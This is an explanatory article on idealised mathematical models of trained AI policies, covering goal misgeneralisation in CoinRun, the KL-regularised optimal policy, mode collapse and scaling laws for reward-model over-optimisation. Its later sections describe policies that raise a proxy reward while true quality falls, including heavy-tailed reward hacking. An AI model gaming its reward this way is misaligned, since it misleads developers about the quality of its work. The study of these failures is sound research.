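# Idealised models of learned AI policies and whether they predict behaviour beyond training

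## Policies, rewards and what it means to idealise them

An idealised model of a learned AI policy is a short mathematical description of how a trained AI system behaves. The system is usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, while the description may have ten. Researchers write such descriptions to explain behaviour they have already observed and to predict what a system will do in conditions its training did not cover. The predictions are much harder to get right than the explanations, but they matter because developers train AI systems on a limited set of tasks and then release them into a much wider range of conditions.

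CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional platform game, shows the difficulty. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns reward only for collecting a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, after which it reached the coin reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, avoiding the hazards as competently as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skill when conditions change, but its behaviour now fits a different goal from the one that earned reward in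 training.

Three descriptions of the agent fit its behaviour in training equally well: "coin-seeker", "wall-seeker" and "thing that moves right". The coin always lay next to the end wall, so more footage of the same kind would not have helped to choose between them. In general, behaviour in training does not determine which goal an agent has. Langosco and colleagues separated the last two descriptions by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. "Moves right" therefore did better than the other two descriptions, but it became the leading candidate only after the agent had failed, too late to predict what the agent would do when the coin moved.

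### The basic terms

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action, or a language model picks a response, given an input. It is usually a probability distribution, written π(y|x), which gives the probability of response y given input x. For example, if an agent at a fork has π(right|x) = 0.5 and π(climb|x) = 0.5, it goes right half of the time and climbs the other half.

Reward is the number that training assigns to an action or response and tries to raise. In CoinRun as Langosco and colleagues ran it, reaching the coin earns 10 and everything else earns 0. Reward belongs to the training set-up, and it need not match anything that the agent pursues; the CoinRun agent earned plenty of it without caring where the coin was. At the fork, let going right earn 1 and climbing earn 0. The expected reward is then the average over the policy's choices,

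J = Σ π(y|x) R(x, y),

which comes to 0.5 for the even-handed policy. With many inputs, J is also an average over the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of inputs on which the system trains.

Two common ways to change a language model's policy are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses, which makes it more likely to give them. If the examples show someone turning right at a fork seven times in ten, a model that fits them well will turn right with probability 0.7. Reinforcement learning has the model try responses and makes those with higher rewards more likely. If turning right is rewarded more, continued training pushes its probability towards 1. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods in turn to a small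 language model. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of transcripts from two scripted characters left the model playing each about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions that only one character would answer then raised that character's share to nearly 1.

Networks reach their probabilities through scores. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

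A softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 5 to both scores does not change the probabilities, because the odds of one option over another depend only on the difference between their scores. Boltzmann choice applies the same calculation to the values that an agent seems to place on its options.

Policy-gradient training moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. When the parameters are softmax scores, the slope for a single input has a simple form:

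∂J/∂z_i = π_i (R_i − J).

An option's score rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if its reward is below it. At the fork, with both scores at 0, the slope is 0.25 for going right and −0.25 for climbing. One step of size 1 raises the probability of going right from 0.50 to 0.62, and a second raises it to 0.73. Because the slope includes the factor π_i, an option that the policy almost never picks gains almost nothing, however high its reward.

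KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. Between the fork policy after one step (0.62, 0.38) and before it (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.03, using natural logarithms. The order matters, since the divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.37, while in the other direction it is 0.51. KL divergence has two uses in this field. As a penalty, it keeps a policy close to the reference policy from which reinforcement learning began. This penalty leads to the reward-tilted policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the scaled reward. As a score, with p the observed frequencies and q the forecast, it measures how far the forecast was from what happened. The score is infinite if the forecast gives probability zero to something that then happens,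 so a forecast that the agent always goes right would score infinity if the agent ever did otherwise.

### What an idealised model leaves out

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and then predicted which of two objects each agent would go to. Each agent is a network with 4.8 million parameters, while the idealised model has ten numbers per agent, plus 57 that all the agents share. The model leaves out the route through the maze, how pixels become objects, and the chance effects of a particular training run. It predicts only the probabilities that the agent reaches one object first, reaches the other first, or reaches neither.

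An idealised model can safely omit facts that stay constant or do not matter. The description "seeks the coin" omits the fact that the coin and the wall always appeared together, but this did not make its predictions worse during training. To judge whether a model of a trained system is too simple, it helps to ask which omitted facts will change, and when.

Two idealisations of one system can also disagree while each is right about part of it. The CoinRun network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood at the end wall, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. But the actor ran through the wall whenever it could. "Values the wall" therefore describes the critic and "moves right" describes the actor, so a model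 that gave the whole network a single goal would get one of them wrong. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that one phenomenon may have several incompatible idealisations, and records for each theory the object it controls, the assumptions it needs and the phenomena it leaves out. It would be useful to record the same things for models of policies.

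Describing an agent as having goals is itself a modelling choice. Langosco and colleagues check this choice by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if some goal-seeker had produced it with how probable it would be under some fixed rule linking observations to moves. In a small grid world, their method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-directedness for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. They constructed these paths by hand, so the result supports the measure but is not evidence about trained networks. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

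A model can be useful for three tasks, and success in one is weak evidence about the others. It can describe behaviour already seen. It can predict new cases of the same kind, such as fresh CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place. Or it can predict cases of a new kind, such as levels with the coin somewhere else. The model "seeks the coin" succeeds at the first two tasks and fails at the third. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania summarises a framework by Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and others that divides social science in a similar way, with an additional category for estimating the effects of a change. The lab notes that social scientists rarely try to predict unseen outcomes from causal relationships.

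### How conditions can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the conditions in which a system is later used. The term covers several different kinds of change, and a model can work under one kind but fail under another.

The mildest change from training is a change in how often familiar inputs occur. Langosco and colleagues trained some agents with randomly placed coins in just 2 per cent of levels. For those agents, a test with randomly placed coins in every level only makes a rare situation common. They did much better than agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin. Rare exposure does not always prevent the problem, though. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

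Inputs that training never contained are out of distribution, and an agent's behaviour on them depends on which features its network happened to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Brown and Young's maze agents tended to rely more on shape than colour. A general rule taken from either experiment would have misled someone forecasting the other. Agents can still pursue the intended goal on new inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication of CoinRun, agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, and so already separated from the wall, went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

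An intervention fixes a variable that previously moved with others. *Regression and Causality* (2020) distinguishes predictive models, which summarise the data as observed, from causal models, which concern the distribution after an intervention. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) warn against reading the predictions of ordinary models causally, and add that people who use these models to make decisions often need causal predictions. Barzdukas and colleagues intervened on their language model by writing the opening of its response, so that it began with a chosen character's name, and then checked the answer that followed. A record of the names and answers the model produces on its own might not predict its answers when someone else supplies the name.

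A different training history changes the policy even if the test inputs stay the same. Brown and Young found that agents trained on one goal and then on another kept some preference for features of the earlier goal, so a description based only on the latest task is inaccurate even in a familiar maze.

More training or computing power also changes the policy, by moving it further in the same direction. The first step raised the agent's probability of going right at the fork from 0.50 to 0.62. If the probability kept rising at that rate, it would exceed 1 by the fifth step, which is impossible. In the policy-gradient formula, the slope shrinks as the policy nears certainty, so later steps raise the probability by less.

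### What counts as a fair test

A forecaster has to commit to a prediction before seeing the outcome. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose that researchers declare their question, data, metrics and baselines before training a predictive model, register again before testing it, and use the test data only once. They worry that researchers otherwise adjust the problem until the results look good. In one case they describe, predicting whether a social media post would get at least ten re-posts gave accuracies close to 100 per cent, because few posts do, while predicting the number of re-posts from the same data explained about 35 per cent of the variation. Both figures are correct, so a researcher who chose the question after seeing the results could report the more flattering one. They also point out that the standard split into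 training, validation and test data estimates performance only on new examples from the same distribution. To test a model on a different kind of case, researchers have to construct cases of that kind.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could plausibly account for the difference. Langosco and colleagues built their own baseline by making the coin invisible and counting how often an agent would bump into it by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so "moves right" is a good but incomplete approximation of its behaviour. Because a low score can have different causes, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax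 Regret* (2025) checks how agents perform where the intended goal and the wrong one call for the same behaviour, and how well they achieve the wrong goal where the two call for different behaviour. An agent that does well on both has misgeneralised, while one that does badly on both may simply be incompetent.

Directional accuracy is the share of pairs in which the forecast correctly identifies the option the agent preferred. Brown and Young leave out near-ties, where the observed rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. The measure is easy to understand, but it treats forecasts of 51 per cent and 99 per cent alike, whereas KL divergence penalises misplaced confidence. A poor baseline can also make a model look better than it is. Brown and Young's model scores 87.71 per cent, against 0 per cent for a forecast of equal probabilities. That baseline gets 0 because it never picks a favourite,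 and random guessing would get about 50 per cent.

The comparison by KL divergence is more informative. On agents held out from the fitting, Brown and Young's model averaged 0.153 where the equal forecast averaged 0.368. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and applied it to agents with two, it averaged 0.185 against 0.378. This is a real test on a new kind of training history, and the model passes it with some loss of accuracy. The test was only partly blind, because although the model's numbers came from one-stage agents alone, Brown and Young present the model as an explanation of patterns they had already found in agents of both kinds. A stricter test would also fix the model's form before training the agents it has to predict.

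## The policy that reward training should converge to

Researchers can derive the form of the reward-tilted policy before training starts from the quantity that training maximises. For language models, this is usually the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the fluent text it produced before this training. If training finds the best policy for this objective, a one-line formula gives the probability of every response.

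### Deriving the formula

For a single prompt x, the objective is

F(π) = Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) − β D(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and the positive number β sets the price of departing from it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, set out the standard derivation. The prompt stays fixed throughout, so they drop x from the notation and write the KL divergence in full:

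F(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The probabilities must sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, builds this constraint into the problem by adding a term that equals zero whenever the constraint holds:

L = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + λ(Σ π(y) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each π(y) is zero. Since the derivative of π log π is log π + 1, this means

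R(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + (λ/β − 1).

The last bracket is the same for every response. After taking exponentials, it becomes a constant multiplier, whose value must make the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so π* is its only maximum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) also shows that any policy π falls short of the best achievable value by exactly β D(π‖π*). Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same task as matching the distribution π*.

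### A worked example

Take a prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy usually gives A, which earns nothing, while B and C each earn 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1.478 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

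At β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e², or about 7.4. The three weights add up to 2.917, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and A's probability falls almost to zero. B is twice as likely as C in both cases, as it was before training.

At β = 0.5, the reward-tilted policy scores 0.54 on the objective, and other policies score lower. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.30. Always answering B earns the full reward of 1, but the penalty for moving so far from the reference policy is 0.80, which leaves a score of 0.20.

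### What the formula predicts

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work with the ratio between two responses, because Z cancels:

log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β.

If two responses earn the same reward, the last term is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as before training at any value of β. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer, but it doesn't make a rare correct answer any more likely relative to a common correct one.

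When right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) on every prompt. At β = 0.5, if the reference policy's accuracy on a prompt is 30 per cent, it rises to 76 per cent, but if it is 1 per cent, it rises only to 7 per cent. The same β therefore has very different effects on models of different strength. Dymetman calculates that, to reach 90 per cent accuracy, a model that starts at 10 per cent needs a β of 0.23, and one that starts at 50 per cent needs 0.45.

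A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its reward, because the penalty for using it would be infinite. This prediction is strict for an agent that cannot take some action at all, but weaker for language models, because a softmax gives every option some probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the formula would make a one-in-a-trillion response almost certain if it alone earned a reward of 1. No practical run would sample that response, so the formula predicts the result of training poorly in this case.

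Small values of β also make the policy very sensitive to differences in reward. Suppose that C earns 1.1 instead of 1. At β = 0.5, B is still 1.6 times as likely as C. C becomes more likely than B once β falls below 0.144, and at β = 0.01 it is about 11,000 times as likely. The same exponential magnifies any error in the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every action some probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few actions. But this guarantee is very weak. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that with β at 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference policy.

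The formula also has a practical use in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) summarises how direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this. The method starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt and a record of which response people preferred in each pair. It assumes that the odds of preferring one response depend on the difference between their rewards. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the difference. Developers can then train the policy directly on the preferences, without first building a separate reward model. In the worked example at β = 0.5, the log-ratio term is 0.46 for C and −0.54 for A. Neither is the true reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

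### Tests of the diversity prediction

Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on a few kinds of response and neglects others that would score about as well. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula's account of it in a small simulation with two regions of high reward. The first region earned 0.75 and the second earned 1.0, but the reference policy favoured the first, with log probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. From these numbers alone, the formula implies a switch in the preferred region at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the trained policies, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

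They then changed the rewards to make the optimal policy more varied, giving each good response a bonus that grows with its rarity under the reference policy. In the worked example at β = 0.5, this would raise C's reward from 1 to 1.35, making B and C equally likely. The method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules. This fits their explanation, but a bonus for rare answers would probably increase diversity under most other explanations too.

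If rewards differ slightly and β is small, the optimum concentrates on the best response. But if all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy, so the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper claims more than the formula supports. Dymetman proves that, as β shrinks towards zero, the reward-tilted policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. In the worked example, that means two-thirds B and one-third C. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse if the reference policy was already lopsided, because the rarer correct answers stay rare, but the formula does not make them any rarer relative to the common ones.

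Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a training method that does give such a reason. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, in this case a sampled correct answer. The copy gives higher probability to responses that resemble the answer it has seen. The optimum has the same form as before, except that the reward gives way to a measure of how much seeing a correct answer raises the probability of a response:

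π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(E[i(y)] / (1 + β)),

where i(y) is the log of the response's probability with the sampled answer in view, divided by its probability without it, and E averages over sampled answers. Two correct responses can now receive different scores. If seeing a correct answer always doubles the probability of B and leaves C unchanged, the ratio between them grows from 2 to 4 when β is 0, and to 2.8 when β is 1. Common responses are likely to benefit most, since the sampled answers tend to resemble them.

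The researchers compared self-distillation with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. In a simulation with 100 actions, two separate blocks earned equal reward. GRPO covered both blocks whenever β was above zero, as the formula predicts. Self-distillation collapsed onto the block that the reference policy slightly favoured, at every value of β tested.

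Their language-model experiments point the same way but are less direct tests. They measured pass@k on science questions, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With Qwen3-8B, self-distillation averaged 72.7 per cent with one attempt and 78.7 with sixteen, while GRPO averaged 71.9 and 83.6. The contrast was sharper with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, where self-distillation averaged 69.1 and 75.5 per cent and GRPO averaged 62.0 and 84.0. Materials science was an exception for Olmo, with self-distillation ahead on both measures.

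They also trained models to find paths through graphs in which several routes led to the target, some shorter than others. Self-distilled models did well on familiar graphs but failed when the test graphs blocked the routes to one of two possible endpoints, which meant a model needed a wider range of routes. GRPO's routes were not very diverse either until they added a reward for diversity. The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, but in these experiments the teacher changed along with the student, so the formula may account for only part of the lost diversity.

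The results of such tests depend on the measure used. On the science questions, self-distilled models had higher entropy than GRPO models at the level of individual tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. They varied their wording more but solved fewer new problems when given extra attempts.

### Why a real run can miss the optimum

According to Dymetman, researchers have repeatedly found that training with right-or-wrong rewards raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, when k is large. Sometimes pass@k falls below that of the model before this training. On a prompt it was trained on, the reward-tilted policy's pass@k cannot fall below the reference policy's, because its chance of a correct answer on each attempt is at least as high. Either the training runs miss the optimum, or the drop occurs on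 prompts outside training, for which the policy was never optimised.

Training can miss the optimum if the network cannot represent it. Dymetman built a case small enough to calculate exactly, with 27 possible sequences of three symbols. The nine sequences whose first and last symbols match count as correct. The policy chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot reliably make the third symbol match the first, except by repeating one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on just one of them. The ideal policy would have given about 49 per cent to the six correct sequences that mix symbols, which the trained policy rarely produced.

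Training can also fail to reach an optimum that the network can represent. When Dymetman gave the policy both earlier symbols as input, so that it could represent the ideal distribution, gradient ascent still collapsed at small values of β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem. Small values are fragile partly because the objective then provides almost no incentive to preserve diversity, even though the optimum still does so. In the worked example, always answering B scores only 0.04 less at β = 0.1 than splitting the probability two to one between B and C. At β = 0.001 the difference is 0.0004.

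Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence. Standard training minimises D(π‖π*), which heavily penalises a policy for using responses that the target avoids, but penalises it less for omitting some of the target's good responses. The opposite direction, D(π*‖π), penalises such omissions more heavily. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to the first view that direction matters only when the policy is too inflexible to match the target, since a flexible enough policy reaches the same optimum either way. This is mathematically correct, but Dymetman argues that language models often are too inflexible. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et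 al., 2026) reports that changing the divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. The change should have helped less if the models could have matched the standard optimum perfectly.

Some developers drop the penalty. With β at zero, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same expected reward, so the objective does not favour a varied policy over one that repeats a single answer. Which of these policies training reaches then depends on the starting point and the path of training, and policy-gradient steps can widen the gap in probability between equally rewarded responses. Nicolicioiu and colleagues defend using the formula even for runs without an explicit penalty, arguing that training usually stops early and leaves the policy close to where it began. For any given expected reward, the reward-tilted policy is the closest one to the reference,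 but a run that stops early may end at a different policy that is also close.

The way developers collect and use data introduces further errors. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes systems in which some machines generate responses with an older copy of the model while another machine updates the current one. To correct for the mismatch, the update weights each response by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the older copy was. These weights can become extreme, so developers cap them, and the cap biases the update. Zhang's method aims at the same kind of optimum without such weights, but it guarantees the right answer only if the data covers every possible response and the network can represent the target. Ordinary sampling falls well short of that coverage. If a correct response has probability 0.001, a batch of eight samples has a 0.8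 per cent chance of including it.

Shared parameters also make prompts interfere with one another. Suppose that a model answers two prompts with "yes" or "no", and that a single parameter sets the probability of "yes" on both, starting from 0.5. The reward is 1 for "yes" on the first prompt and 1 for "no" on the second. With β at 0.5, the formula gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 on the first prompt and 0.12 on the second. The model cannot match both values, so it stays at 0.5 if the prompts are equally common and settles at 0.73 on both if the first makes up three-quarters of training. Real networks have many more parameters and can separate most prompts. But what they learn on one prompt still affects their answers to others, which is why people expect training to carry over to new prompts.

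### One prompt at a time

The formula's main limit as a guide to behaviour beyond training is that it treats every prompt as a separate problem. The full objective averages F over the training prompts. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, solve it by requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 "independently for each x", which gives each prompt its own Z(x). If the policy can choose its probabilities on each prompt freely, changing how often the training prompts appear, a mild kind of distribution shift, does not change the optimum. The example with the shared parameter shows that the optimum may change for a real network.

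A prompt that never appears in training has zero weight in the average, so the policy's behaviour on that prompt does not affect the objective. If the model with the shared parameter trains only on the first of its two prompts, it will also answer "yes" to the second with probability 0.88. A model with separate parameters for the two prompts would stay at 0.5 on the second. Both are optimal under the same training objective, so the formula does not determine how a trained model will answer the second prompt.

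To predict a policy's behaviour on a new prompt, a forecaster has to specify a reward for that prompt, and the right reward may be hard to guess. Yu and colleagues found that one person's preferences can change from prompt to prompt. One user preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute exam tips. A reward that favoured numbered steps on every prompt would be wrong for the exam tips.

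Knowing the right reward is not enough to predict how a policy will behave outside training. In CoinRun's training levels the coin is always at the end wall, so rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the wall imply the same reward-tilted policy there. When the coin was moved, the trained agent mostly ignored it. A forecaster also needs to know how the network generalises, meaning which features of the training prompts it learned to respond to and how it will respond to new combinations of them.

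## Curves that predict reward as training goes on

The reward-tilted policy describes where an idealised training run ends, but it doesn't account for errors in the reward. Many rewards are only proxies for what developers want. A common one comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. A policy can raise this network's score by writing responses that people would not prefer, so developers need to know how true quality changes during training and when to stop. Researchers have tried to forecast this by fitting a simple curve with two or three constants to part of the data and extrapolating.

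### How over-optimisation sets in

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. They scaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

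They optimised the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n puts more pressure on the proxy. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 nats for 1,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

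With enough optimisation the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain.

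Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b exp(a/b − 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 samples. Sixteen samples already give a score of 0.99. The score falls to 1.16 at 60,000 samples and would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples.

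If a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at 20 nats. If the true value of b were 10 per cent lower, the peak would move to 35 nats, whereas the same error for best-of-n sampling would move it only from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. The stopping point for reinforcement learning is therefore much harder to forecast. But the curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who stopped at 20 nats instead of 35 would still get a score of 2.06, close to the maximum of 2.13.

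### How well the curves extrapolate

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000, and they report that its predictions were accurate. The extrapolation was fairly short, because a sixtyfold increase in samples raises d by only 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best, which makes its success weaker evidence. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds near the start of training. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and their extrapolations underestimated it at high KL divergence.

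The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so one can forecast the peak for a proxy of a new size. The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A curve fitted to best-of-n sampling is of little use for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, and vice versa. For the same change in gold score, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, so KL divergence is not a general measure of how hard a policy has been optimised. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle closer to its starting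 point, much as stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, the gold score should never decline as the proxy score rises. Choosing a response with a high proxy score partly means choosing one whose noise happens to be high, but some of the gain is real. With equal variances, half of it is, so the gold score keeps rising. Because the gold score does decline, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or some other failure is involved.

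*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a good fit is weaker evidence than an advance prediction.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the gold score should at first rise in proportion to d. Let K be the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let R be the true reward of a response, with mean μ under that policy. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

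gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) log E[exp(t(R − μ))],

where E averages over the reference policy's responses. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the second term is tσ²/2. The choice of t that makes the bound tightest then gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

A second proven limit depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Under both limits, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget K or of log M, whichever is smaller. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow only in line with log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

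The experiments tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and measured the peak gold score on 128 prompts outside the training set. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M for 99.0 per cent, too close to distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the reward-tilted policy, without training any policies. The theory explains a rise and a ceiling better than a fall, since an upper limit on the gain does not imply that the gain will shrink.

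### When the reward error has a heavy tail

The bound above requires the average of exp(t(R − μ)) to be finite. This fails for every positive t if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward U as the true utility V plus an error X. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average proxy reward, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

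A policy can raise its average reward by very rarely producing responses with extremely high reward. Suppose a policy gives responses with reward above some threshold T a total probability of 10/T, and otherwise behaves as before. Raising T makes these responses rarer but more rewarding, so the average gain stays about the same. The KL divergence from the original policy depends on how improbable these responses were under that policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, with a light tail, where it is e⁻ˣ.

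| Tail | Threshold T | New probability of exceeding T | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Light | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy keeps its gain while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but with the light tail the divergence stays at about 10 nats.

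If V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have much more true utility than it. So if the heavy tail comes from the error, the proxy reward can grow without limit while true utility gains nothing. This result holds even if the error and the utility are not independent. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so at least one of these conditions probably fails in practice, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that X and V are independent.

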